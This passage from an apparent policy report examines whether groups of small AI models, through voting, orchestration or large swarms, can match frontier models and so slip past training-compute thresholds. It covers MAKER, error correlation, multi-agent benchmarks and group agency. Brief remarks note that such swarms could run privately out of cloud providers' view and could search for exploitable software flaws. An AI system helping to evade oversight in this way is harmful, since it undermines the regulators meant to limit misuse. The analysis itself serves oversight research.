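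| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k by one makes an error on each step about 99 times rarer, so the group can take on a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps:

k ≈ (ln s + c) / ln(p/(1−p))

Here c depends only on the target chance of success, and is about 3 for a target of 95%. At p = 0.99, meeting that target requires a lead of 4 votes for a million steps and 7 for a trillion.

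The model's accuracy affects the number of votes needed much more than the length of the task does. On average, a step takes about k/(2p−1) votes, where p is the chance that a vote is correct and k is the lead an answer needs to win. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps correctly, a model that is right 99% of the time needs about 4 votes per step, and one that is right 90% of the time needs 10. At 60% accuracy it needs about 210, and at 51% about 21,000. In principle, any model that is right more than half the time can work, but a weak model soon needs so many votes that it costs more to run than a strong one.

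Voting also takes more computation per move when each agent handles more moves at once, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match on every move. At p = 0.99, a usable vote takes about 2.7 times as much computation per move when each agent handles 100 moves, and about 23,000 times as much when each handles 1,000. MAKER works because it votes on individual moves. Voting on complete solutions would be impractical at this length.

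### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured each model's error rate on random samples of moves, which they could do cheaply because they knew the right answer to each move. They then used the formula to project what a full run would cost with each model. The cheapest was gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI whose parameters anyone can download. For the full run they chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest of the proprietary models, because its online service was more reliable over millions of calls.

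The target was a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of k = 3. The table gives only 34% for that lead because it assumes the model makes 1 error in 100 moves. At 1 error in 1,000 moves, which is closer to the measured rate, the same lead gives a 99.9% chance.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most needed only the first three votes. One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes because the model often misread which disk was on top of a peg. Two groups of wrong votes contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as competing answers.

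Single models had done far worse on the puzzle. In its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes earlier tests by researchers at Apple. Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, two advanced models of the time, failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If gpt-4.1-mini is below that threshold, a group of models below it has done something that a single model above it could not. However, the comparison favours the group, because the single models had to write out the entire solution without tools. Someone could also divide the puzzle among copies of the larger model.

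### How much compute trained these models

OpenAI has not published the training compute of gpt-4.1-mini. The nearest published comparison is GPT-4o mini, an earlier small model, which Epoch AI puts between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The full-sized GPT-4.1 is probably above 10^25, although Epoch AI calls that judgement speculative. So gpt-4.1-mini is probably below the EU threshold, perhaps not by much, and almost certainly below the American ones.

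The evidence for gpt-oss-20B is better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and the smaller one almost ten times fewer, or a little over 210,000. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in an 8-bit one. Even at the higher speed with no idle time, training the smaller model would have taken less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fifth of the EU threshold. The chip-hours may leave out some later reinforcement learning, but that would have to be several times larger than the main run to bring the model up to the threshold.

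Nobody has reported a full run with gpt-oss-20B. The projection relies on an average error rate from a sample, and a sample can miss a rare move on which the model is nearly always wrong. If the projection holds, a full run would take very little inference compute. The model uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, so three million calls of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI says the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a person could run the whole system at home, where no cloud company would see it.

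### Steps on which a model is usually wrong

The formula assumes that the model is equally reliable on every step. Suppose it is right only 40% of the time on one step and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Voting until one answer leads by 3 votes then settles that step correctly 23% of the time. More voting makes this worse, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers the figure to less than 2%. The whole task can't succeed more often than that step does, however easy the other million are.

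In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps n red and n blue pieces along a row of squares, which takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes, as in MAKER. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11 (143 moves), 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13 (195 moves).

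Most moves were easy, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It typically chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical letters. In the Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier, and o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles of up to 12 disks.

Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's rule for discarding answers and doubted that it would catch errors a model makes consistently. The rule might catch some such errors, because a program that counted the pieces, as MAKER's counts disks, would reject any row with one missing. Their own fix was to have the model predict eight moves ahead and to combine forecasts that began at neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone.

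Epoch AI considers it likely that o4-mini was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the result is directly relevant to sub-threshold models. GPT-5.2, a stronger model whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed, also had hard moves, but its error rate on them first exceeded 50% at n = 15, compared with n = 12 for o4-mini. A weaker model will probably reach this limit on shorter tasks.

One half is the critical value only in the worst case, when all the wrong votes go to the same answer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and abstains 10%. If it always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a 16-vote poll 7.4% of the time. If its wrong votes are spread evenly over 32 answers, the right answer wins 88.7% of the time. For voting to work, no single wrong answer can be more likely than the right one.

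Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so adding votes helps only if the model is right more than half the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b for a realistic task, judging whether coding agents had met particular criteria. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training that model took between 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. On 19.8% of the criteria, most of the model's nine attempts were wrong, so a majority vote of all nine gave the wrong verdict. Accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the same nine attempts determined which criteria were in the group, so the size of the group is more informative.

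### Carrying out a plan and finding one

MAKER's prompt contained the complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues call following a given strategy "execution" and distinguish it from "insight", working out how to solve a problem. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, but the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution.

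The distinction between execution and insight affects what the experiment implies for risk. A criminal who has a detailed, tested procedure mostly needs it carried out, and a group of small models could do that if each step is easy enough. But finding an unknown flaw in software takes insight, and MAKER has not shown that a group can provide it.

A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out how long models could keep going without a mistake, so they chose a puzzle in which every move is easy to check. This is a fair defence, but it limits what the result shows about useful work. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models which failed to write out the moves could write a program that produced them. When every step follows a fixed rule, one agent that can run code doesn't need a million voters. Voting is more useful for steps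 that require reading or judgement but still have one right answer, such as sorting a million documents into categories.

Ordinary code can also make small models more useful without any voting. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested nine models on requests to edit a three-dimensional scene. The models ranged from one with 494 million parameters to Anthropic's frontier models, which may exceed every threshold. When the models had to write the whole command, the best scored 89%. The smallest scored 27%, and 51 of its 88 answers were unreadable. When a program identified the objects and operation in each request and left the rest to the model, the smallest model's score rose to 85% and the best score to 90%.

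The five small models in the test are almost certainly below the EU threshold. The largest, with 14.8 billion parameters, would have needed more than 110 trillion training tokens to reach it, about seven times as many as Kimi K2 used. But the improvement came from a human-written program that relied on labels people had attached to the objects. On the one open-ended task, naming an unlabelled object, the smallest model scored 67% and the two strongest scored 100%. That task had only nine test items, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

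In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had a group of gpt-4.1-mini agents find its own way of dividing up the multiplication of large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on each part down to a fixed depth. Other agents solved the smallest pieces, and the system combined the results, again by vote. With enough votes, the group solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones, better than a single agent in both cases. Unlike MAKER in the Towers of Hanoi, the system found the division itself. Still, long multiplication is a standard school method with one right answer, so this is only a small step towards insight.

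In November 2025 Cognizant described MAKER as suited to "flawless execution of a known plan" and named planning and idea generation as the next goals. No version of MAKER for open-ended work appears to have followed. One obstacle is that voting depends on identical answers, and two good plans for the same project may share hardly any sentences. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers are equivalent, but that model can be wrong too. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds that some tasks, including open-ended writing and planning without intermediate checks, may not divide into reliable steps.

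Systems for open-ended work therefore tend to divide it into larger pieces and check the results instead of voting. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that split most of its 104 test tasks into two to four parts, then checked the work and repaired it where necessary. A good check can help even where voting would fail. By Aksu's calculation, passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. If those rates are 90% and 10%, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has a 79% chance after passing. This assumes that the checker does not share the blind spots of the model that produced the answer. Software tests often meet that condition, but a second copy of the same model may not.

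Single models have also improved since the MAKER experiment. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code during training. An agent on this kind of task can correct its mistakes, so it does not need a million perfect steps in a row. Opus 4.7's training compute is undisclosed and may be above the thresholds. MAKER offers no obvious way for smaller models to do the same job, because nobody can list the steps in advance and many different programs would be correct.

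## Why adding agents often stops helping

Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the agents make, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Shared-error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the mistakes of different agents coincide, from 0 (independent) towards 1 (identical). This correlation limits how much adding agents can help, and is the simplest objection to the idea that a group of models can do what none of its members can.

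### How shared errors limit a group

Suppose N agents each estimate a number, such as the cost of a project, and a program averages their estimates. Every agent's error has the same variance (its average squared size), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a standard result for the share of one agent's error variance that remains in the average:

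ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Each agent's error has a part shared by all the agents and a part specific to that agent. Averaging shrinks the specific part as N grows but does not reduce the shared part. With ρ = 0.2, averaging a hundred agents leaves 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of a single agent's error variance. About 4.8 independent agents would do equally well, since 1/0.208 ≈ 4.8. However many agents are added, averaging them cannot reduce the variance more than averaging 1/ρ independent agents would, which is 5 in this case.

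| Agents | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.2, going from 5 agents to 100 takes twenty times the inference compute and does not even double the group's worth.

Majority votes have a similar limit. In Liu and colleagues' model of voting, all the agents cast the same vote with probability ρ and vote independently otherwise. If each agent is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.2, even a very large group will be wrong at least 2% of the time. That may be acceptable for one question, but the group would have at most a 13% chance of getting a hundred steps in a row right. On the same model, shared failures in MAKER's error-free million-step run must have been very rare. If about one vote in 1,000 was wrong, even a ρ of 0.003 would probably have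 produced at least one wrong move.

Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model, so a mixed group can reach a higher maximum accuracy. This gain shrinks if the added models are less accurate. A developer can measure the error correlation, ρ, by running several agents on the same questions and checking how often they fail together.

### When a group beats one agent on the same budget

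Shared errors are one of three constraints in Liu and colleagues' theory. The others are the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once, and the loss of information in messages. An orchestrator with a 100,000-token window can read at most a hundred reports of 1,000 tokens each, whatever the budget. Shorter reports make room for more agents but leave out more of what each agent found.

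Arranging agents in a tree gets around the limit on how much one agent can read. Small groups of agents each report to an intermediate node, which passes a summary up to the next level. Liu and colleagues prove that if context were unlimited, no such tree could beat a single decision-maker who reads every report, because summaries can lose information but can't add any. Chains, in which each agent hands its output to the next, do worse. If each hand-off preserves 90% of a weak signal and no agent adds new evidence, about 35% of the signal remains after ten hand-offs.

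The theory compares a tree with one agent that has the same total budget. It concerns yes-or-no questions and measures ability by bias, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for always being right. An accuracy of 52.5% is a bias of 0.05. When a single agent spends compute x on a question, its bias is approximately

bias ≈ k × x^β

where k is a constant. The single-agent exponent β describes how quickly the agent improves as it spends more. At β = 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies the bias by about 1.6. The compute here is inference compute, so the group's rival in this theory is the same model thinking for longer, not a larger model.

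In a tree where b agents report to each node and the node takes a majority vote, every layer multiplies a small bias by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

Here γ is the share of the bias that survives a message. The factor g shows how much a vote among b independent agents multiplies a small bias, and it is 1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five. The organization exponent is

s = ln α / ln b

and a tree of N agents has about N^s times the bias of one. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the tree's bias by 2^s and the single agent's by 2^β. While the bias is still small, a tree with a large enough budget wins only if s exceeds β.

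Take 25 agents in five groups of five, each with a bias of 0.05. Each group votes, and the five results go to a final vote. Suppose messages preserve 90% of the bias (the reader gets one vote in twenty wrong) and ρ is 0.2. Then

α = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.875) = 1.53

and s is about 0.26. Two layers raise the bias from 0.05 to about 0.117, or from 52.5% accuracy to 55.8%.

If each agent uses 1,000 tokens for thinking and sends 100-token messages, the tree uses 25,000 tokens for thinking. Its 30 messages add another 6,000, because one agent writes each message and another reads it. A single agent that used all 31,000 tokens would reach 55.0% with β = 0.2, slightly below the tree, and 57.0% with β = 0.3, above it. The two tie when β is about 0.25. This is a little below s because messages use part of the tree's budget.

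When agents communicate poorly, adding more of them can make the group less accurate. If messages preserve only 60% of the bias, trees with five agents per group improve on their members only when ρ is below about 0.24. Above that, each new layer brings the group closer to guessing. Even a tree that works well cannot exceed 98.6% accuracy with the values in the example, however many layers the developer adds.

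Liu and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed 0.5 when agents pass on only a yes or no and each node takes a majority vote. If a single agent improves faster than that with more compute, no such tree can overtake it at this stage. Agents that exchange reasons or confidence levels might not be subject to this limit.

The tests of the theory used simulated votes, with no language model involved. Its predictions depend on ρ, γ and β, so applying them to real models would require measuring all three for each model and task. Small models may well write and read messages less reliably than large ones, which would lower γ, but they may also gain less from thinking longer, which would lower β and favour the group.

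### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested real models in 260 configurations across six benchmarks and five architectures. One architecture was a single agent. In the other four, agents debated as peers, reported to an orchestrator, reported to an orchestrator but also had some discussion with peers, or worked independently while a program joined their outputs. The standard groups had three working agents. Every configuration used the same tools and prompts, and single agents got more rounds of reasoning to match a group's total budget.

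| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best group | Change with the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to one agent, so the best group raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all groups and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

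The logs help explain the two extremes. On a financial question, one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third studied the company's operations, which gave the orchestrator three useful reports to combine. In the Minecraft task, a single agent needed only three steps. It looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget discussing the work.

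Groups of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. It is only approximate, because the best groups gained on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and barely gained on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the term for this decline in benefit is statistically significant in the simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for the results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

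If the pattern is real, it partly supports the case against model-based thresholds. A weaker model succeeds less often alone, so it has more room to gain from working in a group. But even after a large gain, the group may still perform far worse than a stronger model.

The study reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times among independent agents whose work nobody checked, compared with 4.4 times in groups with a central orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Unchecked groups failed on about 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The program that combined the independent agents' outputs did no voting, so the result does not apply to a system like MAKER. In the study's regression, which controlled for other differences between architectures,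 error amplification had no significant effect on success.

The regression explains only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents scores 0.360, so detailed measurements of communication add little. The full regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but for each of three newer models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best.

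The smallest of the nine main models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, may fall below the EU threshold. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better as they grew to seven agents, then declined. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated as peers peaked at a smaller size. This is weak evidence that less capable models can benefit from somewhat larger groups, though no group in that test had more than nine agents.

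### Parallel coding agents

More recent evidence comes from programming, where commercial products already let one agent delegate work to others. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's coding tool Codex build whole programs, either with a single agent or with a main agent that could run up to 20 sub-agents at once and typically started between seven and ten. They scored each program on tests the agents could not see.

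On 30 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark ProgramBench, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 76.2% of the tests at an average cost of $5.69. With sub-agents, it passed 77.4% at $18.32. On a second benchmark, NL2Repo, sub-agents raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% and the cost from $3.02 to $11.56. When both setups had spent the same amount, the single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so the 1.2-point gain on that benchmark is small compared with chance variation.

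Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped working too early. On 16 hard tasks, sub-agents added 8.8 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A single agent gained 6.7 points, for much less money, from a short instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before rebuilding it. The gain from sub-agents fell to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked for longer before stopping.

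Groups did better in some very long runs. Lyu and colleagues gave agents three hard tasks with budgets of up to 20 hours and told them to continue whenever they stopped. On one task, a program for displaying differences between files, the group finished clearly ahead of the single agent at equal cost with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. On another its lead was not significant, and on the third it fell behind. Part of the advantage came from starting new conversations. A lone agent with a long history kept making small changes to the same code, while an agent with an empty history made faster early progress from the same point. The groups also divided their code into more files and shorter functions.

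OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of these models, and the Sol models may well exceed every threshold. A less capable model might gain more from sub-agents, since the gain shrank as the models improved. But when a GPT-5.6 Sol agent delegated to GPT-5.6 Luna, whose list prices are about 95% lower, the group scored 65.3% on NL2Repo and 74.0% on ProgramBench. A single Sol agent scored higher on both and cost less.

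Dividing a task into roles does not always require several agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) combined the roles of small teams of GPT-4o-mini agents into one prompt. A single call could then divide up a mathematics problem, solve it and check the answer, which had previously taken three agents. Across three benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points, and token use fell by 54%. The programming benchmark tested only whether the code had valid syntax, and both versions scored 100%.

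GPT-4o mini is probably below the EU threshold, so Li's result is directly relevant to models below it. But the result covers only teams whose members can take turns and see the same history. Li excludes debates, independent samples such as MAKER's votes, agents with private information, and groups of different models, because a single agent cannot faithfully reproduce them.

### Small models against one larger model

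Comparisons at equal cost show whether a group of models is good value, but a threshold on training compute does not limit what a user spends running models. An attacker may accept four times the cost if a group of unregulated models can do the job at all. For oversight, a useful test would compare a group made entirely of sub-threshold models with a single model above the threshold, and give the group a larger budget.

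*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. Its orchestrators divided 400 problems of eight kinds among cheap models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and could not use tools or answer directly. The best of the cheap models working alone, GPT-5 mini, averaged 24.4 points out of 100. The group averaged 50.5 with the much stronger GPT-5.4 as orchestrator and 25.2 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model.

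The Qwen orchestrator uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so its developer would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. The group it led scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini alone, but only because of mathematics, where the group scored 69 and GPT-5 mini scored 20. Across the other seven kinds of task, the group averaged 18.9 and GPT-5 mini averaged 25.0. The mathematics result is still notable because the same cheap models scored only 60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as orchestrator. A group led by Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training compute is unknown, averaged 33.1, and Haiku alone averaged 23.8.

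These results suggest that a good orchestrator can get much more from small models than they achieve separately. The benefit is hardest to get when no large model leads the group. Gao and colleagues scored how well the orchestrators divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. The orchestrators were worst at combining results, and weaker models especially so. A group led by GPT-5.4 may also contain a frontier model under the American laws, in which case that model's developer already has duties. The benchmark did not test any large model alone, including GPT-5.4, so it cannot show whether a group of small models would have matched one.

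Kim and colleagues' supplementary tests include a more direct comparison. On web research, single agents running on two flagship models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2, succeeded on 36% and 45% of tasks respectively. A group running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is cheaper than Pro, succeeded on 48% with an orchestrator and 40% when its members debated as peers. However, all three models had the same score on a general capability index, so the group was not making up for a much weaker model. Google has not disclosed how much compute trained either Gemini model, and Flash may itself exceed the EU threshold.

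Neither study compares a group of models all confirmed to be below the EU threshold with a single model confirmed to be above it. MAKER probably does, but only on a puzzle whose solution its designers already knew.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a mathematical result that seems hard to reconcile with a limit on useful group size. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite values in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the run used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to check it.

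Mathematics is well suited to large groups of agents because a reliable checker can identify a correct proof even if only one agent finds it, whereas a majority vote would reject it. If each attempt at a difficult step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. That chance is lower if the agents tend to overlook the same ideas.

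Checking also makes it easier to combine work. Once a computer has verified an intermediate result, another agent can build on it without reading or trusting the proof. That agent needs only the short statement of the result in its context window, and the check prevents mistakes in the proof from spreading. By contrast, an orchestrator combining forty pages of market research must judge the quality of every part.

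The Navier–Stokes agents may have had only part of this advantage. OpenAI's formal check came after the 88-hour search, so the agents presumably exchanged ordinary mathematical arguments while they worked. A Lean proof also establishes only the statement written in Lean, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem.

It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because no one has reported how far a hundred agents, or a single agent with the same budget, would have got. The agents may also have benefited from a promising method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for irregular forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI assistants, extended it to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and published their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says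 OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool.

The agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but a leading model from a frontier laboratory in 2026 is very probably above the EU threshold and may well exceed the American ones. The result therefore shows what a large group can add to a model that the laws are meant to cover. The same method would work with a smaller model only if its agents sometimes succeeded. If each attempt had a 1 in 10 million chance of success, 10,000 attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success, and the group would need a thousand times as many attempts to match the odds in the earlier example.

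Without an automatic check, large groups of agents can produce more than anyone can use. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available agents open-ended research assignments in optimization theory and the physical sciences. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs that would take the two researchers an estimated several months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but reviewing the work now took longer than producing it. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the study does not show that much smaller models could do comparable work.

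Some dangerous tasks also have a reliable check. An attacker can run an exploit for a software flaw on a private copy of the program and see whether it gives access. Lyu and colleagues list the search for such flaws, along with mathematics, among the tasks where a correct attempt is easy to select and the work is easy to divide. A group of sub-threshold models can succeed at these tasks without agreeing or writing a coherent report, as long as it makes enough attempts that at least one member is likely to succeed.

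## Abilities that belong to a group and to none of its members

If one of 10,000 agents finds a proof, the group has succeeded, but the ability may belong entirely to that agent. People often use "emergent" to describe an ability that belongs only to the group, but the term has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of emergence

The weakest kind of group ability is doing more of the same work. Twenty agents can summarise twenty reports in the time one agent needs for one, but a single agent would eventually finish all twenty. Extra agents can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds, as when they search for software flaws.

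A group has a joint ability in a stronger sense when it can do something that no member could do alone, even with more time. Suppose one agent can open a company's private records but cannot run code, and another can run code but cannot open the records. Together they can run a statistical analysis of the records, which neither could do alone.

Emergence can also mean that a group pursues a goal none of its members holds. The group need not gain any extra ability for this to happen. For example, a committee may be slower and less competent than its best member and still consistently follow a policy that no member would have chosen.

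A training-compute threshold applied to each model may miss a capable system if the models can do things together that none can do alone. If the group has goals that its members lack, testers may be unable to predict its conduct from tests of those members.

Whether an ability belongs only to the group depends on what a single member is allowed to use. A single call to gpt-4.1-mini could not have made MAKER's million correct moves, but a program could have produced them by running one instance at a time and clearing its memory before each vote. The new ability came from the procedure, and running instances in parallel only saved time. A law that covers only the model leaves out the procedure, whether the instances run in parallel or one at a time.

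### Groups with goals of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit published an influential theory of group agents in 2011. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's later version the most systematic recent account of group agency.

According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021), an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its surroundings based on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets these conditions. A company can also meet them, through its accounts, its targets and the work of its staff.

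List argues that some groups are literally agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations treat states as strategic players. List holds that researchers have a provisional reason to accept that a group is an agent if they can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify. Neither do striking workers, because their individual goals are enough to explain the strike. The members of a group agent may still disagree about what the group should do.

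A voting rule alone can lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, which should go out only if it is tested, legal and affordable. Each agent believes that a different one of these conditions has failed and that the other two are met. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and a script that counts the votes releases the program. Yet a tester who asked the agents individually whether to release it would find that all three were opposed. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

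One strange decision does not make a group an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent if a model with a single decision-maker and a single goal correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes the members' circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the actions that the critic scores highly. The actor's goal is a high score and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. They prove that, in a simple one-step version, the whole system behaves like a single agent that maximises the reward.

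They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and found that whether a country behaved like an agent depended on its voting rule. After the simulation changed the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their error was 89% smaller than if they had assumed no change in pollution. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9% larger.

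Jørgensen and colleagues require an agent to change its behaviour in at least some circumstances. Without this requirement, the test could be too easy to pass, because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock, for example, would count as a perfect agent that is indifferent to everything. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members all follow fixed policies cannot pass. The simulation offers a method for finding group agents among AI systems, but it involved no language models, so it doesn't show how common such agents are.

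### Synergy and the exclusive-or

Joint abilities need a different measure, synergy, which is the information about an outcome that several agents provide together and none provides alone. In the simplest case, one agent sees the first of two fair coins, another sees the second, and the question is whether the coins differ, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. Neither observation alone helps, because the other coin is equally likely to match or not, but the two together give the answer.

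Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Question | Bits from agent A alone | Bits from agent B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coin heads, if both agents see the same coin? | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Is A's coin heads, if B sees a different coin? | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
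| Do the two coins differ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Real groups usually have all three kinds. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should call a group's behaviour emergent only if the group carries synergistic information about the outcome of its task. This would make claims of emergence precise enough for an experiment to refute.

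The measurement depends on how the analyst defines redundancy, because the data for two agents provide only three equations for four unknown quantities. The number of quantities grows so fast with the number of agents that a full analysis is impractical for six or more. Researchers therefore usually study pairs or triplets and combine the results.

Riedl and Rosas add that agents need to differ to produce synergy, because perfectly synchronised copies can only repeat each other's information. Copies of one model might still produce synergy, since a developer can give them different instructions or documents to read. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it an open question how much synergy such groups can produce.

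Synergy is a poor measure of how capable a group is. Anyone who sees both coins can say at once whether they differ, so the pair's high synergy comes entirely from how the information was divided. MAKER gets an impressive result with little synergy. Its votes work mostly through redundancy, since several instances report the same move and their agreement makes it more trustworthy.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

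Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

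The game is hard for agents that behave identically. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137, and every agent searches by repeatedly halving the range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, and then 12, for a total of 120. They soon find that 13 is too low and 14 is too high, and no whole number lies between them. The group can win only if some agents behave differently, for instance if seven guess 14 and three guess 13.

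Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. All the agents used GPT-4.1, whose training compute is probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

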